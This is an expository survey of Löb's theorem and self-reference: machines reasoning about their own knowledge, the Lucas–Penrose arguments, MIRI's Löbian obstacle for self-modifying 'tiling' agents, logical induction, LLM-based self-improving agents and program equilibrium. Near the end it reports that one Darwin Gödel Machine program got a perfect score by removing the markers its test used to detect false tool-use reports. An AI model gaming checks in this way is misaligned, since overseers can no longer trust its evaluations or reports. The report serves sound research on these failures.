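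The mathematics is not in dispute. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends Artemov's construction to set theory and agrees that it leaves Gödel's theorem untouched. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, gives an exact criterion. If a machine can check F(x) for each x, then PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on just when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then for every x, F(x)". For the series C(n), this is the triviality that if PA is consistent, then it is consistent. (Gadsby notes that selectors obtained in this general way don't meet Artemov's informal requirement.)

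PA therefore proves that every C(x) is provable. To conclude that every C(x) is true, we have to assume that what PA proves is true, at least for sentences of this kind, and by Löb's theorem PA can't prove that assumption.

Artemov claims that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI, because a formal system can verify its "actual derivations". It can, but a machine could also check any particular derivation by looking at whether its last line is 0 = 0′. The barrier concerns proofs the machine hasn't yet seen, and a selector helps with those only if the machine already trusts PA.

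Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA also has no selector proof of the consistency of PA⁺, which is PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom. If it had one, then by Gadsby's criterion PA would prove that the consistency of PA implies the consistency of PA⁺. PA⁺ would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

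## Can a machine know which machine it is?

A program can compute its own source code, but Löb's theorem severely limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt combined the two subjects by studying machines that reason about their own knowledge. He showed that such a machine can't know both which program produces its knowledge and that everything it knows is true, though it can know either one alone. These results bear on an old argument that the human mind is not a machine.

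### An operator for knowledge

Suppose we ask a machine to list everything it knows about numbers and about its own knowledge. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) identifies the machine with this list, so "the machine knows P" means only that P is on the list, whether or not the machine is intelligent or conscious. A machine is factive if everything on its list is true. A machine that lists nothing is therefore factive, and one that lists every sentence isn't. A machine that lists the theorems of PA is factive if PA is sound, but it doesn't know that it is factive, because none of PA's axioms are about the machine's knowledge.

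Epistemic arithmetic, which Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed in the 1980s, adds such axioms. Its language is that of PA with an operator K, and KP means that the machine knows P. For all sentences P and Q:

1. KP, if P is a truth of logic.
2. K(P → Q) → (KP → KQ).
3. KP → P.
4. KP → KKP.

The machine also knows each of these axioms and the axioms of PA. Under axiom 3, the machine is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. K(KP → P) is the further assumption that the machine *knows* axiom 3.

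K is an operator on sentences, like "not", rather than a property of code numbers. The diagonal lemma applies only to properties of code numbers, so it doesn't give us a sentence that is true if and only if the machine doesn't know it.

### Why the machine can't know both

Now suppose that the machine knows its own code. This means that there is a program e such that, for every sentence P, the machine knows that KP holds if and only if e lists P. Whether e lists P is a question of arithmetic about e and the code number of P. The diagonal lemma therefore gives a sentence G for which PA proves that G holds if and only if e doesn't list G. Alexander's proof continues as follows:

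| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G ↔ e does not list G | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | KG ↔ e lists G | the machine's code |
| 3 | KG ↔ ¬G | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | KG → G | factivity |
| 5 | G | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | KG | the machine knows lines 1, 2 and 4, and can derive line 5 |
| 7 | ¬G | lines 3 and 6 |

Line 5 holds because if G were false, the machine would know G by line 3, so G would be true by line 4. Only line 6 requires the machine to know that it is factive. If it is factive without knowing it, the argument stops at line 5, and G is true but the machine doesn't know it.

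Löb's theorem leads to the same conclusion, because a machine that knows its own code can replace KP with a statement of arithmetic, and K then behaves like □.

G can also be a statement about an ordinary program. A machine that knows its own code can work out a program h that halts on input x exactly when the machine knows that program x runs forever on input x. The sentence "h runs forever on input h" can then serve as G, because the machine knows it if and only if it is false.

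*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) mentions the gloss "a machine cannot know its own code" for this contradiction. The gloss leaves out the assumption that the machine knows factivity, the axiom that whatever it knows is true. Alexander points out that Reinhardt's proof didn't list this assumption, but had a rule by which the machine knows all the axioms, including factivity.

### Knowing that one is some machine

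Reinhardt conjectured that a machine can know that it is factive and also know that it has *some* code, as long as it doesn't know which. Similarly, someone who holds every ticket in a lottery knows that one will win, but not which one. In symbols, the difference is between K∃e and ∃eK, where ∃e means "there is a program e such that". Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2001), a review of Carlson's paper, expresses the two claims as "I know I am a Turing machine" and "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one".

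The difficulty is showing that such a machine's axioms are true. Suppose the machine knows whatever follows from its axioms, and KP → P is one of them. This axiom is true only if the consequences of the axioms are true, but to show that, we would first have to know that the axioms are true.

For a machine with no axiom about its code, Alexander gives a short solution that goes back to Kleene. He first reads KP as "P follows from the axioms, and P is true". This definition isn't circular, because whether KP is true depends on the shorter sentence P. On this reading KP → P holds trivially, and one can check that the other axioms hold too. Everything that follows from the axioms is therefore true, so we can drop "and P is true" without changing whether KP is true.

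This doesn't work directly if the axioms include "some program lists what I know". A program can list all the consequences of the axioms, but there may be no program that lists exactly the true ones. We can't drop the requirement that the consequences be true until we have shown that all the axioms are true, including the one about the program.

Carlson solved the problem by dividing the machine's knowledge into stages. The stages are ordinals, numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond all the natural numbers. Each K gets a stage α, and KᵅP means that P follows from axioms that mention only stages below α. The axiom KᵅP → P mentions stage α, so we check it only after we have checked all the axioms that KᵅP depends on. Working upwards through the stages, we can show that all the axioms are true. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) explains the method and extends it to several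 machines.

The remaining step is to remove the stages. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, so only finitely many stages appear in it. Carlson showed that one can replace the high stages in a proof with lower ones that have the same pattern, so certain later stages add no new knowledge about sentences from earlier ones. One can then erase the stages and return to a single K.

*Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) proves more generally that a truthful machine whose knowledge is sufficiently "generic" can be taught that it is truthful and remain truthful. Roughly speaking, knowledge is generic if it stays true whatever else the machine comes to know. "I have some code" is generic, but "My code is n" is not, because once the machine learns something new, n no longer lists everything it knows.

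### Knowing exactly which machine one is

The alternative is to keep the code and give up known factivity. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs such a machine. For each number n, let Σ(n) be the set of these axioms:

1. Axioms 1, 2 and 4 of epistemic arithmetic, and all truths of logic with numerals in place of their variables.
2. The axioms of PA, with induction also for formulas that contain K.
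3. For each formula P(x), the statement that for every x, the machine knows P(x) if and only if program n lists the pair of x and P.
4. KA, for every axiom A in the set.

The machine knows whatever follows from Σ(n). For most values of n, the third group of axioms is false. For example, if program n lists nothing, then according to these axioms the machine knows nothing, even though it knows all of PA.

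We therefore need a value of n for which the claim is correct. A computable function f turns n into a program f(n) that lists, as pairs, everything that follows from the axioms of Σ(n). By Rogers's version of the recursion theorem, there is an n for which programs n and f(n) list the same pairs. For this n, the program that the axioms describe lists the machine's knowledge.

All the axioms are true when K means "follows from Σ(n)". Truths of logic follow from any axioms, and whatever follows by modus ponens from consequences of Σ(n) is also a consequence. PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, including induction, which holds for every property. The third group is true by the choice of n, and the fourth is true because every axiom follows from itself. KP → KKP is true because any proof of P from Σ(n) uses finitely many axioms A, and Σ(n) also contains KA for each of them. These yield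 KP by axioms 1 and 2, so KP also follows from Σ(n).

Since all its axioms are true, everything the machine knows is true. The argument isn't circular this time, because the machine's factivity isn't one of the axioms. We can prove that the machine is factive, but we can't consistently add this to what it knows. If we added KP → P to the axioms, along with the claim that the machine knows it, the seven-line argument would show that Σ(n) is inconsistent for every n.

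### Machines that know one another

In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander writes about theories instead of knowing machines, to avoid what the paper calls a "philosophical distraction". But the results also apply to machines. Suppose that we rank infinitely many machines in such a way that nobody can keep going down the ranking for ever, such as by numbering them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Alexander constructs two kinds of family:

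- Every machine knows the exact code of every machine, including its own, and knows that all the machines below it are factive.
- Every machine knows the exact codes of the machines below it, knows that they and it are factive, and knows that every machine has some code.

In the first family, machine 2 knows its own code and trusts machines 0 and 1, but not itself. In the second, it also trusts itself, but knows only the codes of machines 0 and 1.

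Rankings that go down forever are impossible if the machines also know some basic facts about computable ordinals, the ordinals that a program can describe. Suppose machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B is factive. Then A can list all the descriptions that B knows to describe ordinals, and A knows that B is right about them. From this list, A can construct a description of an ordinal greater than all of B's. So if each machine in an infinite sequence knew the code and factivity of the next, the least ordinal greater than all those a machine knows how to describe would get smaller at every step. This is impossible because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

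It follows that two such machines can't each know both the other's code and factivity. If A and B are the same machine, this gives Reinhardt's result again, without using a sentence like G. But if the machines' language has no term for computable ordinals, some rankings that descend forever are possible. Alexander's proof is indirect and doesn't produce an example.

### Is the mind a machine?

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel asked similar questions about people. Here KP means "an idealized human mind can prove P", and we assume that everything such a mind can prove is true. Gödel's disjunction is the claim that either no program lists exactly the mathematical statements the mind can prove, or there are mathematical truths the mind can never prove.

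To see why, suppose a program lists exactly these statements. They are all true, so by the incompleteness theorem the program omits some true statement. It also omits that statement's negation, because the negation is false. The mind can therefore neither prove nor refute the statement.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, agrees in a sense, because Reinhardt proved the disjunction in EAT (epistemic arithmetic with axioms for truth). Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but didn't claim to have proved it.

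The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed this in a 1961 paper. For any consistent machine that proves statements of arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that the machine can't prove but that we can see to be true. So, Lucas argued, no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

But to see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, we must know that the machine is consistent. Otherwise we know only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which still lists the argument among the objections to conscious computers, states that insightful people can intuit the consistency of "many" formal systems. Lucas needs more than this, because there may be one system that proves exactly what we can prove, and we may be unable to establish its consistency.

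Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis to show how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every number has a certain property, which a machine can check for any given number. If the hypothesis were false, checking a counterexample would refute it in PA, so PA with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether it was. Anyone who could tell for *every* system whether it is consistent could solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so assuming that the mind has this ability already assumes that it isn't a machine.

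Artemov objects to Lucas on different grounds. He argues that machines can prove their own consistency, because PA has a selector proof of PA's consistency. His objection depends on the disputed claim that a selector proof is a proof of consistency. The objection that we may not know the machine to be consistent works even if Artemov is wrong.

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967; reprinted as Benacerraf, 2003), Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, accepts Benacerraf's point that his argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

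Reinhardt's and Carlson's theorems make Benacerraf's possibility precise. They concern three claims about the idealized mind, which Reinhardt called mechanistic theses:

| Thesis | Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some program lists what the mind can prove. | yes (Reinhardt) |
| Strong | The mind knows that some program does. | yes (Carlson) |
| Super strong | There is a program that the mind knows to do this. | no (Reinhardt) |

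So if EAT is consistent, nobody can prove in it that the mind isn't a machine. Lucas would need further assumptions to prove this, though the result doesn't show that the mind is a machine. Koellner argues that EAT's assumptions are already generous to Lucas. Its ideal mind knows every truth of logic, and most of these have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe.

Benacerraf's conclusion that we couldn't know which machine we are also depends on our knowing that we are factive. According to notes by Hao Wang that Koellner quotes, Gödel saw that if some computer is equivalent to our mathematical intuition, then either we don't know exactly which computer it is or we don't know that it works correctly. Carlson's machine is an example of the first case, and Alexander's of the second. Real mathematicians sometimes make mistakes, so the second case seems at least as close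 to our own situation.

### Penrose's new argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in 1989, and in 1994 published a new one that doesn't assume we could know which machine we are. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the system F proves exactly what I can prove.
2. Everything I can prove is true, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F".
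3. F′ therefore has a Gödel sentence G′ that is true but that F′ doesn't prove.
4. I have just proved that if I am F, then G′ is true.
5. Since I am F, F proves this as well, so F′ proves G′, which contradicts step 3.

The argument relies on two principles. Step 2 assumes that whatever I can prove is true, and step 5 assumes that once I have proved something, I can also prove that I can prove it. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, David Chalmers's review of Penrose's 1994 book, grants that our reasoning is sound and suggests that defenders of AI reply that a sound system captures our abilities but can't show its own soundness. That reply answers the older argument, which assumed that we could know which system captures our abilities, but the new argument has a different fault.

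To state "I am F", Penrose has to compare what F proves with what I can prove, for all sentences at once. This turns K into a property of code numbers, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that holds if and only if I can't prove G. The seven-line argument then works without any mention of a program. G is true if I can't prove it, by the way it was constructed, and also true if I can, because everything I can prove is true. I have now proved G, so G is also false, which is a contradiction.

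John Myhill published a version of this contradiction in 1960, and Richard Montague published another in 1963. Stern points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that the two principles are therefore inconsistent even before Penrose mentions machines. This means they prove both that the mind isn't a machine and that it is.

If the principles are restricted to sentences of arithmetic, the argument fails because they no longer apply to "I am F". In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that the usual restrictions either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or need further presuppositions. Stern constructs a consistent theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the result implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory.

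Gödel hoped that solving paradoxes of this kind would lead to a proof that the mind isn't a machine. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) tests this hope in DTK, a system where sentences about truth and provability can themselves be true or provable. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable and Penrose's new argument is invalid, but neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted, even with stronger principles about what the mind can prove. Koellner doubts that any plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

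## Can a reasoning system trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A program that can replace itself with a new version has to judge the new version before running it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to do this by proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as a program with a single lifetime, divided into time steps, in which it receives inputs, produces outputs and collects rewards. Its goal is to maximize the reward it can expect in its remaining time.

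The initial software has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, deals with the environment. A proof searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the software itself. One axiom might be that the total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain input equals 11. The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule, so it can't insert a false step.

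Along with each proof, the searcher writes a program called switchprog, which would rewrite the software. The machine runs switchprog only after proving a "target theorem", which states that making this rewrite now leads to higher utility than keeping the current software. Keeping it would let the search continue and perhaps find a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

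The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove from its axioms to be an improvement. With limited time and memory, it must also ignore those whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". That is hard to accept, since programmers routinely improve software by testing it, without proofs.

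Another difficulty arises if the new software keeps the proof searcher, because the software will then make its own rewrites based on proofs that don't exist yet. To show that those rewrites will be useful, the machine needs to show that whatever the searcher proves is true.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the abstract in *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) and counted the difficulty among the key open problems on its research agenda. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. It makes no difference whether the agent modifies itself or builds a separate machine because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out,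 an agent's future self is just another part of its environment.

Let G be a goal in a world simple enough for PA to describe, and let A be an agent that takes an action only after proving in PA that the action leads to G. Agent A is considering whether to build agent B, which follows the same rule.

1. Before building B, A must prove that building it leads to G.
2. From B's source code, A can prove that if B takes an action b, then □(b → G).
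3. To conclude that b really does lead to G, A needs the reflection principle □(b → G) → (b → G), for every action b that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this principle only for those actions for which it already proves b → G.

So this argument works only if A can prove in advance that every action open to B leads to G. If some of those actions would be harmful, A can't prove this, even though B would never take them. And if A has to work out all of B's decisions beforehand, there is little reason to build B.

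MIRI's Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires an agent to reason about its smarter successors without predicting their actions in detail. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could make such predictions would already be as smart as its successors, so a less intelligent agent has to reason about them in abstract terms.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a toy model to show exactly what goes wrong. A program is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it receives, as its successor. A program is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Programs can consult an oracle that always correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence.

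Let X be a program that answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, X is a winner, but it rejects an exact copy of itself. To see why, let N be a program that answers no to chocolate. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that N is a winner, so X would accept N and wouldn't be a winner. PA can prove this. So if PA proved that X is a winner, it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do unless it is inconsistent.

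### Trust that runs out

One way to avoid this problem is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA with added axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Let Xₙ be the program that answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if Tₙ proves that Y is a winner.

X₁ accepts X₀, because T₁ proves that X₀ accepts only winners. Similarly, X₂ accepts X₁, and X₁₀₀₀ accepts X₉₉₉. But each handover drops one level, so after 1000 of them X₀ is in charge, and it rejects its own copy. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of what we'd want from self-improvement.

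Starting with a stronger system only postpones the problem. A program whose system includes all of the Tₙ can accept Xₙ as its successor for any n, but that choice fixes the number of remaining handovers.

### The 2013 constructions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a fixed level. Nik Weaver, who describes both in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), calls them clever but finds that they have "a nonstandard flavor".

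An idea called parametric polymorphism lets every agent use the same system. It replaces the level n with an unspecified number κ. In the toy model, call a program a 0-winner if it answers yes to chocolate, and a (k+1)-winner if it answers yes to chocolate and accepts only k-winners. A winner is then a program that is a k-winner for every k. Let PA_κ be PA with a new constant κ and this axiom:

If κ > 0 and PA_κ proves that a program is a κ-winner, then the program is a (κ − 1)-winner.

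Now let X answer yes to chocolate and accept Y if and only if PA_κ proves that Y is a κ-winner. PA_κ can prove that X is a κ-winner. If κ = 0, X only has to answer yes to chocolate. If κ > 0, the axiom guarantees that every program that X accepts is a (κ − 1)-winner, as the definition requires. So X accepts a copy of itself, that copy accepts another, and so on without end.

Each appeal to the axiom lowers κ by one, so this is not the unrestricted trust that Löb's theorem rules out. The axiom is trivially true for κ = 0. If it is true for κ = k, so is everything PA_κ proves when κ = k, which makes the axiom true for κ = k + 1. By induction, the axiom is true for every κ, so every program that X accepts is a real winner. PA_κ cannot carry out this induction itself.

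The systems can also get weaker forever without becoming weaker than PA. Benja Fallenstein described an infinite descending sequence of this kind in a 2013 note. In one such sequence, the system Sₙ is PA with the axiom "if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent". If set theory is consistent, PA proves the condition for each particular n, so every system proves the next one consistent.

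Such systems are consistent. Set theory proves that if set theory were inconsistent, the condition would fail from some number on. The systems from there on would add only a trivial axiom to PA, so they would be sound. Each earlier system is sound if the next one is, so all of them, including S₀, would be sound too. Set theory therefore proves that if it is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent. If S₀ were inconsistent, set theory could prove that as well, and so prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second theorem.

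The systems in the sequence can be consistent only because PA can't prove that every system proves the next one consistent. Suppose PA could prove this, and let I be the sentence "every system in the sequence is inconsistent". If PA proved I, each system would prove both that the next one is consistent and that it isn't, so I would be true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA would prove □I → I. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove I, and all the systems would be inconsistent.

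Both constructions suit goals of the form "this never goes wrong". Goals that require something to happen eventually are harder. Suppose each agent must either press a button or build a successor that will ensure the button gets pressed. If every agent trusts its successor, every agent can leave the job to the next one, and nobody ever presses the button. In *On the Löbian obstacle*, Bak quotes one of MIRI's introductions for new contributors, which warns of such "indefinitely deferred actions".

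Tiling also requires a suitable environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. It also shows that causal graphs with a particular structure meet this condition.

### Does the agent need a proof?

People rely on their own reasoning without having proved that it is sound, and perhaps an agent could do the same. It would believe that its logic, L, is sound as a precondition for using L, not as a theorem of L. This belief would cover all proofs in L, including a successor's, so the obstacle would seem to disappear.

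However, the belief must affect what the agent does. An agent that acts only on proofs in L will still reject its copy, whatever it believes outside L. Adding the soundness of L as an axiom gives a stronger logic, L′, which is sound if L is. An agent that uses L′ can trust a successor that uses L, but not one that also uses L′. If the new axiom instead states that L *together with this axiom* is sound, Löb's theorem makes the result inconsistent.

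The agent could instead use its successor only as a source of proofs. PA is strong enough to check any particular proof, so the successor's beliefs about its own soundness wouldn't matter. Weaver makes a related proposal, in which the second agent is allowed to think but not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it can't modify some parts of its source code. The drawback is that the original agent, or the protected part of its code, must control every action.

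Another suggestion is that A doesn't have to prove that B is reliable, only that B is reliable *if A is*. This sounds modest, but in the toy model it is disastrous. Let X answer yes to chocolate and accept Y if and only if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". Consider N again, the program that answers no to chocolate. Since N isn't a winner, the sentence PA has to prove is equivalent to "X is not a winner". If PA proves this, X accepts N, and is therefore not a winner. PA can follow this argument, so it proves

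□(X is not a winner) → X is not a winner

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X is not a winner. So X accepts N, and its doubt about itself is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A could more safely assume only that PA is consistent. But an agent that acts on whatever PA proves under this assumption is using PA⁺, which is PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom. It rejects its copy for the same reason as before, with PA⁺ in place of PA.

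Bak objects that MIRI had no good reason to consider only systems as strong as PA, and suggests looking at programming languages in which every program halts. Bak hopes some practical languages of this kind can prove their own consistency, but isn't sure that tiling agents would need this ability. Willard's systems can prove their own consistency, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead changes the assumptions about knowledge and belief. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem.

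Bill Hibbard questions the focus on proof in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argues that an agent in the real world has to start from assumptions about how likely various environments are and how far it can rely on its memory. A proof based on those assumptions is, in his view, no more reliable than a statistical estimate based on them. MIRI accepts that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but in 2015 it considered such proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor.

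### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilities, so an agent might be able to trust its own reasoning to a high degree instead of proving it sound. Paul Christiano and colleagues explored this in 2013. They considered a reasoner that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P. They proved that such an assignment can be coherent and also satisfy a reflection principle: whenever

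a < P(φ) < b

for rational numbers a and b, the reasoner assigns probability 1 to the statement that this is so.

The diagonal lemma still produces a troublesome sentence, L, which is equivalent to "P(L) < 1/2". If P(L) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of this, and hence of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. So P(L) must be exactly 1/2. This is consistent because the reflection principle gives the reasoner its own probabilities only to within an interval. It can know that P(L) is between 0.499 and 0.501 without knowing whether P(L) is below 1/2.

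A reasoner can be accurate about its own probabilities in this way without trusting them. If it trusted them, then on learning that it assigned L a probability of at least 1/2, it should consider L at least that likely. But L is false if P(L) is at least 1/2, so the probability of L given that information is 0. The proof that P exists also doesn't provide an algorithm for computing it.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a system such as PA and keeps revising these probabilities as it runs. We can treat the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets the prices so that no polynomial-time trading strategy with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits. If some easily recognizable kind of true sentence stayed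 underpriced, a trader could keep profiting by buying shares in those sentences, so their prices have to rise.

A similar argument gives the algorithm a form of trust in its later self. When today's reasoner considers the case in which a later version assigns φ a probability above some threshold, it should itself consider φ about that likely in that case. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this trust gives the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. A sharp threshold would bring back the problem with L, so the theorem uses a gradual one, which counts cases near the threshold only in part.

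The guarantees hold in the long run, so we can't use them to judge how accurate the probabilities are on any given day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. And it only forms beliefs, while an agent also needs a rule for acting on them. MIRI's 2013 abstract had already described finding a fundamental decision rule for self-modifying probabilistic agents as an open problem.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) work on such a rule. Their agents maximize expected utility. An agent's policy specifies an action for each possible observation, and some actions modify the policy. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, any self-modifying policy does as well as one that behaves the same way without modifying itself. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never has a reason to prefer self-modification.

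Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result. Since a single computation makes all the decisions, no version of the agent has to trust another, and the Vingean principle plays no part. They turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with probability r, then pressing red is worth 5r dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r). It therefore presses red whenever r is more than 2/3, and would do better to modify itself to press green both times.

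The theorem for this agent assumes that the agent doesn't face such coordination problems. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then look for more realistic assumptions, such as that each modification changes only one response and can't trigger further modifications. They present all these results as sketches.

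### Replacing proofs with tests

Several recent systems are named after the Gödel machine but drop its requirement of proof. They rely on large language models, which can write plausible changes to a program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) observes that the Gödel machine had no feasible implementation until such models were available.

Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent rewrites its own code while running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent does this by "monkey patching", or replacing parts of a program in memory. The agent can change both how it solves problems and how it looks for improvements, and it uses feedback from test problems to decide what to try.

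*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of programs that write code. In each round, the system picks some of these programs, has them modify their own code, and tests the results. It adds only the new programs that still work to the archive. Because the archive holds many programs, a version with a mediocre score can lead to a better one later. The language model and the process that manages the archive stay the same throughout. The programs never have to trust one another's reasoning, because this fixed outside process selects them.

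The gains were large. The table also includes the agent from Robeyns (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which edits itself in a similar way but doesn't borrow Gödel's name:

| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 28.0% | 64.2% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, repairs to real software | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, programming in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
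| Robeyns's coding agent | a random subset of SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |

A program that scores well isn't necessarily good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) therefore choose which programs to modify by how well their descendants do, rather than by the programs' own scores, as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. This is closer to what Schmidhuber's target theorem requires, because that theorem also takes later rewrites into account.

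Tests can also reward the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues showed that a program can repeatedly pass a time-limited test while getting worse, without any intention to cheat. In a more blatant case, developers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its programs from falsely reporting that they had used software tools. One program got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false reports.

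## What can programs prove about copies of themselves?

Löb's theorem stops an agent from trusting a successor's future proofs, but it can also let a program correctly predict its own next act. One example is the program that halts once it finds a proof that it halts. If we change it so that it writes C once it finds a proof that it writes C, the same argument shows that the search succeeds, so the program finds a proof that it will write C and then writes it.

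But the prediction doesn't show what the program should do, because if D replaced C throughout, the program would predict just as correctly that it writes D. The theorem is more useful when a program's best action depends on what another program does.

### A game between programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get if both cooperated.

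Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. They play only once, so neither can build up a reputation. A program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) call such a program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. They trace it to J. V. Howard, who wrote it in BASIC, and R. Preston McAfee, who used recursion theory, both in the 1980s. The one-line Python program that recognizes its own text would be a CliqueBot if it printed C instead of True and D instead of False.

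Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the strategy in 2004 and introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two identical CliqueBots are an example, because they get 2 each, and a player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) reports that Tennenholtz also proved that comparing texts in this way can support any achievable payoffs that are better for each player than the worst the other could impose.

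But adding a comment to one of the CliqueBots is enough to make both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a remedy in which each program has some small probability of acting without simulating. Another is to replace simulation with proof.

### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

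```
read x
q := own source code
if PA proves that x cooperates with q, cooperate
otherwise defect
```

The third line needs an oracle for now, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

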